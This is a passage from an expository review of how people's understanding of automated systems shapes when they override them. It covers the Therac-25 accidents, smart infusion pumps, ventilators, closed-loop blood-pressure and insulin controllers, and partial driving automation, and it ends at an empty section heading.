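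*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an overdose at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, corrected the entry and started the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed P to continue, and it stopped again with the same message. The patient had felt heat and a thump the first time and was getting up to find help when she restarted the beam. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later.

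Pressing P was reasonable given what the operator knew. Her instructors had taught her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The machine also stopped often. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses.

Explaining the code to her might not have been enough. A sheet on the machine listed Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, and a technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. An operator who knew that would have concluded that the dose was too low, because the display showed 6 units out of 202. But the radiation had probably saturated the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the dose, and the software gave no warning when this happened. To decide against pressing the P key, she needed to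 know that an overdose was possible and that the display could show it as an underdose. Even then she could have prevented only the second exposure, because the first came before any message.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. This time the intercom worked. She heard the patient moaning and rushed into the room, but the patient had already received a fatal dose. Nobody had yet explained the message to her, so the sound, perhaps along with her memory of the first patient, must have prompted her to go in.

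The belief that overdoses were impossible also kept hospitals from taking the machine out of service. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL had told them that recent modifications made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and the hospital's physicist later wrote that this was why they did not believe she had been overdosed. In Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said after the first accident that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre started using it again, and the second accident happened four days later.

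The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, eventually reproduced the fault with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. It occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as practised operators do. If the software had already registered the prescription as complete, one part of the program set up the machine for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast, so no training course could have taught operators about it before then. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner report that the changes to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong, regardless of what the operator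 believes.

### Infusion pumps and the wrong unit of time

Infusion pumps are far more common than radiotherapy machines, and clinicians program them many times a day. Most are now "smart pumps" with a library of drugs and dose limits. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event* distinguishes hard limits, which are absolute, from soft limits, which are advisory. According to the patient-safety organisation ECRI, a nurse programming a smart pump by hand selects the clinical area, the drug and its concentration, enters the patient's weight if the dose depends on it, and then enters either the dose rate or the flow rate, and the pump calculates the other. The limits protect the patient only if the earlier selections are right, because a nurse who picks the wrong drug also gets the wrong limits.

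*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a multicentre study that found errors in 60% of smart-pump infusions, including wrong doses, rates and concentrations, and clinicians overriding or bypassing the limits. Most did no harm. Another study it cites found that pump hardware failed at a rate of less than 0.5%. The 60% includes mistyped entries and presumably some deliberate overrides by people who knew what the limit was for, so it is not a measure of misunderstanding. But some clinicians do bypass safeguards by accident. TechNation, a trade publication for medical equipment technicians, lists "staff unknowingly defeating a safety mechanism" among the incidents ECRI investigates.

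A case from an operating theatre shows how a false belief about a pump can lead to an overdose. In *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events*, Nemeth, Conran and colleagues describe a trainee doctor who had to give a sedative, dexmedetomidine, at 4 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The drug was not in the pump's library. The trainee proposed using the settings for sufentanil, a drug with similar specifications, but the supervising doctor thought it safer to program the pump for dexmedetomidine so that nobody would think the patient was receiving sufentanil.

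The pump had no "clear" function, so the trainee switched it off to erase the old program, a method that worked on other syringe pumps in the hospital. The trainee expected the pump to keep measuring doses per hour, then chose the drug calculation mode to enter the patient's weight. That mode defaulted to doses per minute, and the pump switched units without alerting the user. For a patient weighing 70 kg, the intended dose was 280 micrograms an hour, but a pump set this way would deliver 280 micrograms a minute. The supervisor noticed that the patient's heart had slowed and that the syringe was emptying too fast, and the two doctors reversed the overdose.

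The trainee typed the correct number, and nothing suggests that either doctor misunderstood the drug. They were wrong only about the pump's units. The supervisor could tell from the drug's effects that something was wrong without knowing about the units, much as pilots often discover a mode error from the aircraft's movements. But those effects appear only after the patient has received some of the overdose, and an overdose of a drug with less visible effects might have gone unnoticed for longer.

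Switching a pump off to clear it, unlike clearing a calculator too often, has different results on different models, and hospitals often use several models. Nemeth and colleagues say that clinicians get little training on these devices, and that the training does not cover the range of situations they meet, so they invent their own methods. Obradovich and Woods (1996), in *Users as designers*, had already found this among nurses using a pump adapted to deliver terbutaline, a drug that delays premature labour. The pump had several modes that were hard to tell apart, its alarms were ambiguous, and it gave poor feedback on what it was doing. The nurses had developed strategies to guard against errors that its design could cause.

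Such workarounds show that people have adapted to the device without its designers' help. They do not necessarily show ignorance, since a nurse may avoid a function because she knows it causes trouble. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed similar adaptation when a hospital introduced an integrated, computer-based monitoring system for heart surgery. The system was meant to help doctors, but according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, *Adapting to new technologies in the operating room* (2015), it also placed new mental burdens on them.

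In *Lost in menuspace*, Nunnally, Nemeth and colleagues (2004) had experienced staff at a large teaching hospital program infusion pumps. Their early findings indicated that those with more programming experience were no more proficient. They suggest that the complicated menus prevent users from forming an adequate mental model, but the menus may also be awkward enough to slow down someone who understands them perfectly. The result resembles the finding that experienced pilots explained automation surprises no better than others.

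The effect of a pump's design is easier to see when the same people use several pumps. In *Usability, workload, and error rates across four IV smart pumps*, 31 nursing students programmed the same type of infusion on four models, and their reported mental workload differed significantly between models. Because every student used every pump, differences in the students' knowledge cannot explain this result. However, a high workload does not necessarily mean that a user has a wrong mental model, and experienced nurses might have rated the pumps differently.

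A nurse can also program the pump correctly and still get the wrong result. When she adds a second drug, such as an antibiotic, the pump usually pauses the main infusion and resumes it afterwards. *Secondary Medication Administration and IV Smart Pump Setup* (2021) reports that it is not uncommon for nurses to find that the patient has received only part of the second drug, although the pump was programmed to deliver all of it. Nurses need to understand how to set up the bags and tubing as well as what the screen shows.

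These difficulties with pumps have persisted since the 1990s. Giuliano and colleagues found that complicated interfaces and workarounds were still common, according to a 2025 abstract reproduced in IVTeam's *Intravenous smart pump usability in acute and critical care*.

### Ventilators whose modes share names and behaviour

A ventilator's mode determines what starts each breath, what the machine controls during it, and what ends it. *Partial Ventilatory Support Modalities in Acute Lung Injury*, a systematic review, found that researchers named and defined these modes inconsistently. In assist/control mode, the ventilator delivers a breath whenever the patient tries to inhale, and on a timer if the patient does not. If the patient makes no effort, assist/control becomes equivalent to volume-controlled ventilation, and airway pressure release ventilation becomes equivalent to pressure-controlled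 ventilation.

Two modes can therefore behave identically for days in a deeply sedated patient but differ once the patient starts to wake. A clinician who has used them only on deeply sedated patients has had no chance to learn the difference. According to the review, clinicians and researchers often underappreciate such details.

Manufacturers add to the confusion by using different names. *Protocol for Usability Testing and Validation of the ISO Draft International Standard*, a plan for testing a common vocabulary for ventilators, describes a patient in a neurological intensive care unit. A respiratory therapist from the heart and chest unit changed the ventilator's settings to raise the patient's oxygen level. The change caused barotrauma (injury from excessive pressure), and the patient got worse. The therapist later said the ventilator was unfamiliar and differed from the one in the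 heart and chest unit. Someone with no experience of ventilators would probably have called for help, so knowing a different model may have encouraged the therapist to intervene. A common vocabulary might have helped, but the account does not show that a misleading name caused the error.

Tests of clinicians' knowledge have found large gaps:

- In *Academic Emergency Medicine Physicians’ Knowledge of Mechanical Ventilation*, 210 senior emergency doctors answered 73.4% of nine questions correctly on average, and 59% of them scored at least 70%.
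- In *Knowledge Regarding Mechanical Ventilation and Practice of Ventilatory Care among Nurses*, a survey of about 146 intensive care nurses in Addis Ababa, 66% knew what causes a high-pressure alarm, but 57% did not know what causes a low-pressure one. Some 63% could not recognise whether the ventilator's flow of air matched the patient's efforts to breathe.
- In *Development and validation of a questionnaire*, 15.2% of 554 final-year medical students in Brazil scored zero, and nobody reached the maximum of 20. For 83% of them, the curriculum had included no course on ventilation.

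The Brazilian students who had received more hours of teaching scored higher, with a moderate correlation of 0.55. The emergency doctors' scores were not significantly related to hours of teaching, years in post or how often they managed ventilated patients. Perhaps the first few hours of teaching matter most, and nearly all the doctors had had them. The doctors' scores were related to how comfortable they felt managing ventilated patients, so self-ratings may be some guide to knowledge here, though they are often unreliable.

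All three tests mostly covered when and how to ventilate a patient, rather than the rules a particular machine follows. None recorded what the same clinicians did at the bedside. A nurse who cannot name the cause of a low-pressure alarm may still check the tubing when it sounds, because a colleague taught her to. The tests show that many clinicians supervise ventilators with incomplete knowledge, but not how many wrong interventions result.

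### When should a clinician override automatic blood-pressure control?

In most intensive care units, a nurse reads the patient's blood pressure from a monitor and adjusts a drug pump by hand. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which nurses following detailed instructions for norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, took a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals. To do this job automatically, they built a controller that compares the mean arterial pressure with a target every five seconds and sets the drug's infusion rate *u* from the gap *e* between them:

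*u(t) = K<sub>p</sub> e(t) + K<sub>i</sub> ∫ e(t) dt + K<sub>d</sub> de(t)/dt*

The proportional term, with the constant *K<sub>p</sub>*, responds to the present gap. The integral term, with *K<sub>i</sub>*, adds up the gap over time, so the dose increases if the patient responds weakly. The derivative term, with *K<sub>d</sub>*, reduces the dose when the pressure is already moving quickly towards the target.

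A clinician cannot predict the dose from the current pressure alone, because the integral term also depends on the pressure since the controller started. Sriram and colleagues set *K<sub>p</sub>* to 0.3 and *K<sub>i</sub>* to 0.014 in their computer simulation. If the pressure stays 10 mmHg below the target, the proportional term remains at 3, but the integral term grows from 0 to 8.4 in a minute, so the drug rate keeps rising although the reading has not changed. Once the pressure reaches the target, the proportional term falls to zero and the integral term keeps the drug flowing. Someone who expected the dose to follow the current reading could mistake either behaviour for a fault and override a working controller.

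Sriram and colleagues have tested the controller only in simulations, on a laboratory rig and on two anaesthetised pigs, and have not compared it with human operators. In the pig that received a drug to lower its blood pressure, the pressure stayed within 5 mmHg of the target 93.8% of the time after first reaching it. In the pig that received norepinephrine, the pressure stayed in that range only 56.9% of the time and never settled. This pig was undergoing major surgery and had probably lost a lot of blood, which should be treated with a transfusion instead of more norepinephrine.

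That failure is an example of when to override the controller. The controller measures only blood pressure, so when bleeding lowers the pressure, it gives more of the drug, up to a preset maximum, as it would for any other fall. A clinician who knows this can look for bleeding when the dose rises but the pressure stays low. One who knows only that the controller manages blood pressure might wait for the pressure to recover.

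A faulty sensor is harder to notice because the controller can appear to be working perfectly. If the target is 65 mmHg and the sensor reads 20 mmHg too high, the controller will hold the reading at 65 while the true pressure is 45. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which 30.7% of heart and blood-vessel surgery patients had underdamping, a distortion of the pressure signal that overestimated their systolic pressure by 28.5 mmHg on average. Systolic pressure is the peak during each heartbeat, but the controller uses the mean, so its error might be quite different. At present, clinicians are often the only safeguard. They may notice that the waveform has an odd shape, or that a patient with an alarming reading looks well. A nurse who adjusts the pump by hand has to look at the monitor each time, and automatic control would remove that regular chance to notice a fault.

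Sriram and colleagues suggest that clinicians should override the controller when it loses power, warns of a component failure, or does not reach the target, whether because of the patient or the equipment. They point out that clinicians already disconnect patients from ventilators and ventilate them by hand, which removes the "black box" without anyone having to diagnose the fault. This works because ventilating by hand does not depend on the ventilator. Taking over blood-pressure control is less reliable because, if the sensor is wrong, the nurse will adjust the drug using the same false reading unless she knows to check it against a cuff or the patient's condition.

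Under current rules, the US Food and Drug Administration would regulate the controller as part of a medical device because it drives other equipment. Sriram and colleagues propose indicators that show whether the system is working normally and specific alerts for unexpected pressures or doses. After a failure, the system could also switch to a fixed infusion rate and sound a loud alarm. Clinicians would then need to know that the pump was no longer responding to the patient's blood pressure.

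### Two people watching each other

Clinicians rarely supervise such equipment alone. *Why and How to Approach User Experience in Safety-Critical Domains* (Grundgeiger, Hurtienne and Happel, 2020) notes that researchers have treated the start of general anaesthesia as a supervisory control task. An anaesthetist and a nurse use drugs and equipment to bring the patient to a target state, and they cannot immediately stop the effects of the drugs they have given. Each must also anticipate the other's actions, which makes team mental models relevant.

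*Team mental models and their potential to improve teamwork and safety* (Burtscher and Manser, 2012) reviewed the methods and settings of earlier studies and discussed how the findings might apply to healthcare teams. In an earlier study, *Interactions of Team Mental Models and Monitoring Behaviors Predict Team Performance* (Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues, 2011), 31 pairs of a trainee anaesthetist and an anaesthetic nurse put a simulated patient to sleep. The researchers used concept maps to measure how similar and how accurate each pair's mental models were. Two psychologists coded videos for how much the partners monitored each other and how much they monitored the equipment and the patient's readings, and two expert anaesthetists rated performance with a checklist.

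Monitoring a partner more closely was not always beneficial. In pairs without similar mental models, more of it went with worse performance. Burtscher and colleagues tested this with a regression in which the effect of monitoring can depend on similarity. In simplified form, with *M* for monitoring and *S* for similarity, it is

*performance = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>M + b<sub>2</sub>S + b<sub>3</sub>MS*

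One more unit of monitoring changes performance by *b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>3</sub>S*, which can be negative when *S* is low and close to zero or positive when *S* is high. Monitoring may hurt performance when *S* is low because someone who does not share a colleague's plan misreads what the colleague is doing and neglects other work while watching. But the researchers did not assign pairs to monitor more or less, so pairs could also have watched each other more because the procedure was already going badly. Thirty-one pairs is also a small sample for detecting an interaction.

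Similarity and accuracy also interacted, so together they predicted performance in a way that neither did separately. Measuring both makes sense because two people can agree completely and both be wrong. The doctors in the dexmedetomidine case, for example, apparently agreed that the pump was set correctly.

These mental models concerned the task and the team, not the algorithm of any device, so the study does not show that clinicians who understand a pump or a ventilator supervise it better. It does give a reason to doubt that telling people to monitor more closely will help if they cannot interpret what they see. The pilots who looked at a mode display without registering the mode are another reason for this doubt. To test this for medical devices, researchers would have to measure what clinicians know about a controller's rules, vary how closely they monitor it, and record whether they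 override it when they should.

Clinicians who all understand a device may still disagree about who should override it. Nakarada-Kordic (2016) compared how members of operating-theatre teams thought an emergency abdominal operation should proceed. On average, their answers were 87% similar on the order of tasks but 70% similar on who was responsible for each. For half the tasks, similarity on responsibility was only 51%. If a team is similarly divided over who takes over from a blood-pressure controller, two people may correct the dose at once, or nobody may.

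## What must users of automated insulin delivery know before they override it?

A patient on automated insulin delivery who takes insulin for a high glucose reading can correct the same reading twice, because the algorithm may already have delivered extra insulin for it.

People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose. Glucose below 3.9 mmol/L is low and can quickly become dangerous. Researchers usually judge treatment by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

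### What the algorithm does every five minutes

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose when levels change quickly. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), in *What training and support do people need to make optimal use*, describe what one widely used system, Tandem's Control-IQ, does with the readings. Every five minutes it predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from the readings and the insulin already delivered, then follows these rules:

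| Predicted glucose (mmol/L) | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Above 10.0 | Raises basal insulin and gives a correction bolus, at most once an hour |
| Above 8.9 | Raises basal insulin |
| 6.3 to 8.9 | Delivers the basal rate the user has programmed |
| Below 6.3 | Lowers basal insulin, and stops it at 3.9 |

In sleep mode, Control-IQ aims for a narrower glucose range but gives no correction boluses. A parent who sees a reading of 13 mmol/L in the afternoon can expect the pump to give a correction bolus, but at 3 a.m. with sleep mode on, the pump will only raise basal insulin.

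Control-IQ treats each dose as active for five hours, during which the algorithm can adjust delivery 60 more times. Nobody can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it. If a dose is too large, the algorithm can only withhold further insulin, and the user can eat carbohydrate.

Manufacturers also limit how much insulin the algorithm may give. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* lists situations in which this limit can leave glucose high, including illness, fatty meals and the days before a period. The user then has to give extra insulin manually and risks giving too much. A high reading alone doesn't show whether the algorithm is already correcting it or has reached its limit.

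In most current systems, called hybrids, the user still enters the carbohydrate in each meal and gives a bolus for it. Among 1,341 Italian children using Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, manual doses made up 37% of the insulin on school days (*Achieving Glycemic Targets in and out‐of‐School*, 2026). Users can also change the glucose target, turn on an exercise setting, or leave automatic mode and run the pump manually.

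### A correction on top of a correction

This example uses invented numbers for illustration and is not dosing advice. Leaving out meals and safety limits, the formula in *AIDCare* (2026), a proof of concept for diabetes software, gives a correction dose of

*dose = (G − G<sub>target</sub>) / ISF − IOB*

*G* is current glucose. *ISF*, the insulin sensitivity factor, is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. *IOB*, insulin on board, is insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted.

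A user's glucose is steady at 13.0 mmol/L. Her target is 7.0 and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 3.0, so she needs 2.0 units in total. But the algorithm has already given a correction bolus of 0.9 units and 0.5 units of extra basal insulin, and neither has begun to work. She therefore needs only 0.6 units more.

| What she subtracts | Her dose | Total extra insulin | Glucose afterwards |
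|---|---|---|---|
| Both automatic doses | 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Only the automatic bolus | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Nothing | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

If she subtracts nothing, her glucose will fall well below 3.9 unless the algorithm compensates. It will cut basal insulin as its predicted glucose falls, which may prevent the low. If she normally gets 0.6 units an hour, it would have to withhold about 37 minutes' worth, early enough to make a difference. If she eats a lot of sugar to treat the low, her glucose may rebound and the algorithm will raise delivery again. Fuchs and Hovorka (2021), in *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, suggest considering less carbohydrate than usual for a low, depending on how much insulin the pump has recently delivered.

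A user can easily make the smaller error in the second row by reading the pump's display. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two diabetes societies, the 780G's "Active Insulin" figure includes boluses but excludes basal insulin. Someone who subtracts that figure by hand therefore leaves out any insulin the algorithm has added through the basal rate.

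Late meal doses cause the same problem. In their training guidance, Boughton and colleagues explain that if someone eats without taking a bolus, the system detects the rise in glucose and increases insulin delivery. A user who remembers 40 minutes later and takes the full meal dose will get some of the insulin twice.

### How often do users override, and does it harm them?

Some families override much more than others. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), families using the Omnipod 5 typically overrode the dose calculator 2% to 4% of the time, depending on the child's age, but a quarter of families did so at least 12.5% to 19% of the time. These figures do not separate needless overrides from necessary ones.

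The harm from doing too little is clearer. Close Concerns' *Diabetes Care publishes study assessing glycemic outcomes with Control-IQ and Omnipod 5* (2025) summarises a study of 202 young people who seldom gave boluses. Time in range was 55% with Control-IQ and 47% with the Omnipod 5, and only 10% of Control-IQ users and 4% of Omnipod 5 users reached the usual goal of 70%. In *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop*, an older analysis of device records, people who bolused more spent more time in range and no more time with low glucose. But the analysis counted meal boluses along with corrections, and people who bolus often may also be more careful in other ways, so it can't show whether extra corrections are safe.

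Interviews give a better idea of why people correct too much. Lawton and colleagues interviewed 22 adults who had used Control-IQ for six to twelve months. All had completed an online module on how the system works and passed a quiz, yet several continued to intervene when their glucose rose. One said they "did fight the machine for a good couple of months". Another had given corrections for years and still did so without thinking. Some believed their interventions made the system work less well, although the study didn't measure the effect.

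A lesson about the algorithm was not enough to break these users' habit of intervening. Some found it more helpful when research nurses encouraged them to leave the pump alone. But many wanted to know more about how the algorithm worked, so the module and quiz may not have taught them enough to predict what it would do.

Some users override the system because they doubt it or don't understand it. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, some participants in a trial of an open-source system admitted overriding it whenever they had doubts, and later thought this had been counterproductive. Some mistrusted it because they did not understand how it made decisions, such as why it counted carbohydrate eaten to treat low blood sugar when recommending later doses. Others came to trust it by watching it make sensible decisions and respond faster than they could. As with pilots,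 though, such experience may teach them little about the system's limits.

### Entering carbohydrate that nobody has eaten

Some users get more insulin by entering carbohydrates they have not eaten. The pump calculates a meal dose for the false entry, which can bypass a restriction on correction doses. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes 780G users entering an altered amount to get the dose they want, and notes that Medtronic does not recommend this practice.

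*Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* compared the carbohydrate that 780G users entered in the pump with what they recorded in food diaries. After six months, they were entering 230 grams a day but recording 184. Their median time in range had risen from 79% to 81%. Users may have entered carbohydrate they didn't eat, but they may also have forgotten to record some food in their diaries. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show that the extra entries caused the small improvement.

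Whether users should enter carbohydrate they won't eat to get more insulin depends on the device. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (2025), an Italian expert statement, explains that the 780G reduces a meal bolus when it predicts low glucose, and users cannot turn this feature off. For pregnant women whose glucose stays too high after meals, the statement allows entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than they plan to eat. For Control-IQ, it advises against relying on fake carbohydrate entries, especially in sleep mode, and recommends manual corrections no more often than every two to three hours. A woman who switches pumps but keeps her old method could get the wrong dose.

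### The CARES framework

CARES is a teaching framework that covers these differences between devices. Fuchs and Hovorka credit it to Messer and colleagues. The letters stand for questions about each system:

- Calculate: how does the algorithm work out the insulin dose?
- Adjust: which settings can the user change, and which have no effect in automatic mode?
- Revert: when should the user return to manual mode, and when does the pump do so by itself?
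- Educate: what else does the user need to learn, such as when to bolus and how to treat a low?
- Sensor and share: how does the sensor work, and who else can see the data?

Fuchs and Hovorka used CARES to compare the systems available in 2021. This table shows some of the differences:

| | MiniMed 780G | Control-IQ | CamAPS FX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What automatic basal insulin depends on | Total insulin over the last 2 to 6 days | Basal rates the user has programmed | What the algorithm has learned about the user |
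| Does it give automatic correction boluses? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does changing the programmed basal rate affect automatic mode? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the user change the normal target? | Yes, three choices | No | Yes, from 4.4 to 11.0 mmol/L |

A Control-IQ user whose glucose is high every morning can raise the programmed basal rate for those hours. If he later switches to a 780G, raising the basal rate will have no effect while the pump is in automatic mode. Changing a setting that affects automatic delivery is often a better response to a recurring problem than overriding the system every day. Close Concerns' *ADCES Diabetes Technology Conference 2025 Day #1 Highlights* (2025) reports Medtronic data on nearly 440,000 users of the 780G. Average time in range was 72% overall and 78% among those using the recommended settings. Users chose their own settings, so the settings may not account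 for the whole difference.

In their table, Fuchs and Hovorka recommend that users of all three systems return to manual mode when they are ill or have ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. Users of Medtronic's earlier 670G left automatic mode much more often than users of newer systems do. The 670G required frequent sensor calibration and often dropped out of automatic mode by itself, and many people, especially children and adolescents, stopped using the mode. Newer systems rarely drop out of it. In *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026), Omnipod 5 users spent 98% of their time in automatic mode after a year. They therefore get little practice at managing their insulin manually, which they may have to do when they are ill.

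Clinicians still teach CARES, and Close Concerns reports that it featured at the 2025 conference. But Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians' opinions have shaped most guidance on these systems more than users' experiences have. To find out whether CARES improves overrides, researchers would have to compare people taught with it to people taught another way, and record which of their corrections were needed.

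### What the user knows and the algorithm doesn't

Sometimes the user is right to override because she knows something the sensor can't detect, such as that she is about to cycle home or that her period is due. She can then recognise a situation that the algorithm handles badly before her glucose shows it.

Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026) interviewed five physically active 780G users in Norway for *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*. After one user moved to a more active job, the pump kept dosing for a less active life, and the user's glucose fell too low at least three or four times a day. The user had to turn off automatic mode while the pump adapted. Others needed more insulin than the pump would allow after exercise or on rest days. One offered to sign a document accepting responsibility for the extra dose and was sure it would have improved long-term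 glucose control, though the study could not test this.

These users knew their own needs well, but their workarounds sometimes backfired. Some took the pump off during exercise, or ate without entering the carbohydrate so that the pump would not give a bolus. This helped during the activity, but their glucose was often too high afterwards. When carbohydrate is not entered, the pump's calculations are wrong, and it may still raise insulin when the sensor detects the rise in glucose. To override the system well, users therefore need to know both what they will be doing that day and how the algorithm will respond.

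Some users of open-source systems, which let them change more of the settings, combine those changes with false carbohydrate entries. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman who had used such a system for two years described how she dealt with changing insulin needs. She first changed her basal rate. If that was not enough, she entered fake carbohydrate, knowing it would make the system respond more aggressively. But people who choose these systems are often unusually interested in the technology, and an interview can't show how often their overrides succeed.

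CamAPS FX gives users a safer way to act on what they know. Its "Boost" setting makes the algorithm deliver insulin more aggressively for a while, and "Ease-off" does the opposite. In both, the algorithm stays in control and keeps responding to the sensor. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. They spent a median of 0.0% of the time with low glucose during Boost and 2.1% at other times. This is reassuring, but people usually turn on Boost when their glucose is high, so they are unlikely to go low straight away. If Boost delivered too much insulin, the low might come after it had ended and be counted in the other periods.

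### When the system needs no meal announcement

Some newer systems require less from the user at meals. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes the iLet, whose users enter only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for that time of day. It also reports a trial in which adolescents using the 780G chose from three fixed carbohydrate amounts. They averaged 73.5% time in range, which is above the usual goal of 70% but below the 80.3% averaged by those who counted carbohydrate.

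Fully closed-loop systems need no meal announcements. In the trial behind *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025), 24 adolescents were to use one called CamAPS HX for eight weeks. The researchers told them not to use its Boost and Ease-off features routinely. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, several participants worried at first about giving up control, but all those interviewed had come to trust the system by the end of eight weeks.

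*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a systematic review, found that some fully automated algorithms did better than hybrid systems, in which users announce their meals, while others did no better or worse. An algorithm that detects meals can mistake another rise in glucose for a meal, and may then cause low glucose unless it accounts for earlier insulin. Users no longer have to count carbohydrate, but they have to stop dosing for meals out of habit, because the algorithm may deliver insulin for the same food.

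## How do drivers' beliefs about partly automated cars affect when they take over?

Partial driving automation does only part of the driving, unlike a fully closed-loop insulin system, which handles all insulin dosing, including doses for meals. The driver has to notice whatever the car fails to detect and take over in time. Drivers may fail to do this because they wrongly expect the car to respond to something, or because they think they no longer need to watch the road.

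### What the car misses

The cruise control in a Ford Mustang Mach-E does not respond to stationary vehicles at speeds over 65 mph. The car has two other systems that can respond to an obstacle ahead. Forward collision warning can sound for a moving object that only the radar has detected, but automatic emergency braking acts only when radar and camera data together give high confidence that there is a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A driver who knows that the cruise control will not respond to a broken-down car, but counts on emergency braking instead, is therefore still wrong about what will happen.

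Data from the Philadelphia crash show that the Ford's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the impact. Two seconds before the impact, the Ford was about 64 metres from a stopped Hyundai, but its sensors were tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the Hyundai. Because of the bend in the road, a driver travelling at the Ford's speed of 71 mph could see the place where the Hyundai had stopped for about five seconds, provided no other traffic was in the way. At the speed limit of 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds.

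Drivers can also be wrong about how closely the car monitors their attention. BlueCruise classifies a driver as distracted after he looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back at the road resets the timer. In the San Antonio crash, the driver got warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. He looked mostly at the navigation screen during the last five seconds, but the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. The Philadelphia driver seems to have been holding a phone above the steering wheel, and the system recorded her gaze as on the road. A driver who assumes he is paying enough attention as long as no warning sounds misunderstands the monitoring system, even if he understands the cruise control.

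### What the pedals and the steering wheel do

Drivers intervene mainly through the pedals and the steering wheel, and the effects differ between actions and between cars:

| What the driver does | Car | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Toyota cruise control, as simulated in a study at the University of Iowa | The cruise control goes into standby until the driver reactivates it |
| Presses the accelerator | Tesla Model S, 2019 | The car speeds up, then returns to the set speed when the driver lifts his foot |
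| Steers slightly within the lane | Ford with BlueCruise | The automatic steering stays on |
| Looks away and ignores the warnings | Ford with BlueCruise | The car slows to about 6 mph or stops |

After tapping the brake, the Toyota driver has to keep his own distance from the van ahead until he switches the cruise control back on. Forgetting this is a form of mode confusion. If the Tesla driver accelerates past the van, the cruise control resumes as soon as he lifts his foot, even if he thought he had switched it off. He also needs to know whether the car can still brake for an obstacle while his foot is on the accelerator, a question that became a central dispute after the Key Largo crash.

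### What drivers learn from a description and from driving

Most drivers form some idea of what their car's automation can do before they first use it, from a salesperson, an advertisement or the manual. In *Effects preliminary information about adaptive cruise control trust and mental model*, Beggiato and Krems tested how much this first idea matters. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and split them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description of adaptive cruise control that covered every failure it might have, another read an idealised description that mentioned no failures, and the third read an incorrect description.

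According to Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, drivers' wrong and incomplete mental models became more realistic as they used the system. Drivers who had read the idealised description trusted the cruise control more at first, but their trust fell steadily as they met limits they had not expected. The more drivers had to revise their mental models, the less they trusted and accepted the system.

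These drivers could correct their mental models because they encountered the failures safely. Experience on ordinary roads can instead undo what a driver has learned from the manual. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato and colleagues had 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control drive with it ten times. Limits that the drivers had known about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. The group was small, but the result suggests that reading once about a rare failure does little to prepare a driver for it a year later.

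A simulator can expose drivers to failures that are rare in ordinary driving. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers used simulated cruise control in four sessions. One group encountered only routine situations at the system's limits, while the other also encountered rare ones. Drivers' understanding of the system improved with exposure.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested how 26 people, some of them regular users of adaptive cruise control, reacted when the system failed in a critical situation. The users' mental models influenced their reactions, but their trust in the system did not. If this is right, the loss of trust that Beggiato found may have more effect on whether people keep using cruise control than on how quickly they brake when it fails. But with so few participants,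 the study could easily have missed an effect of trust.

### Do drivers who know the limits take over sooner?

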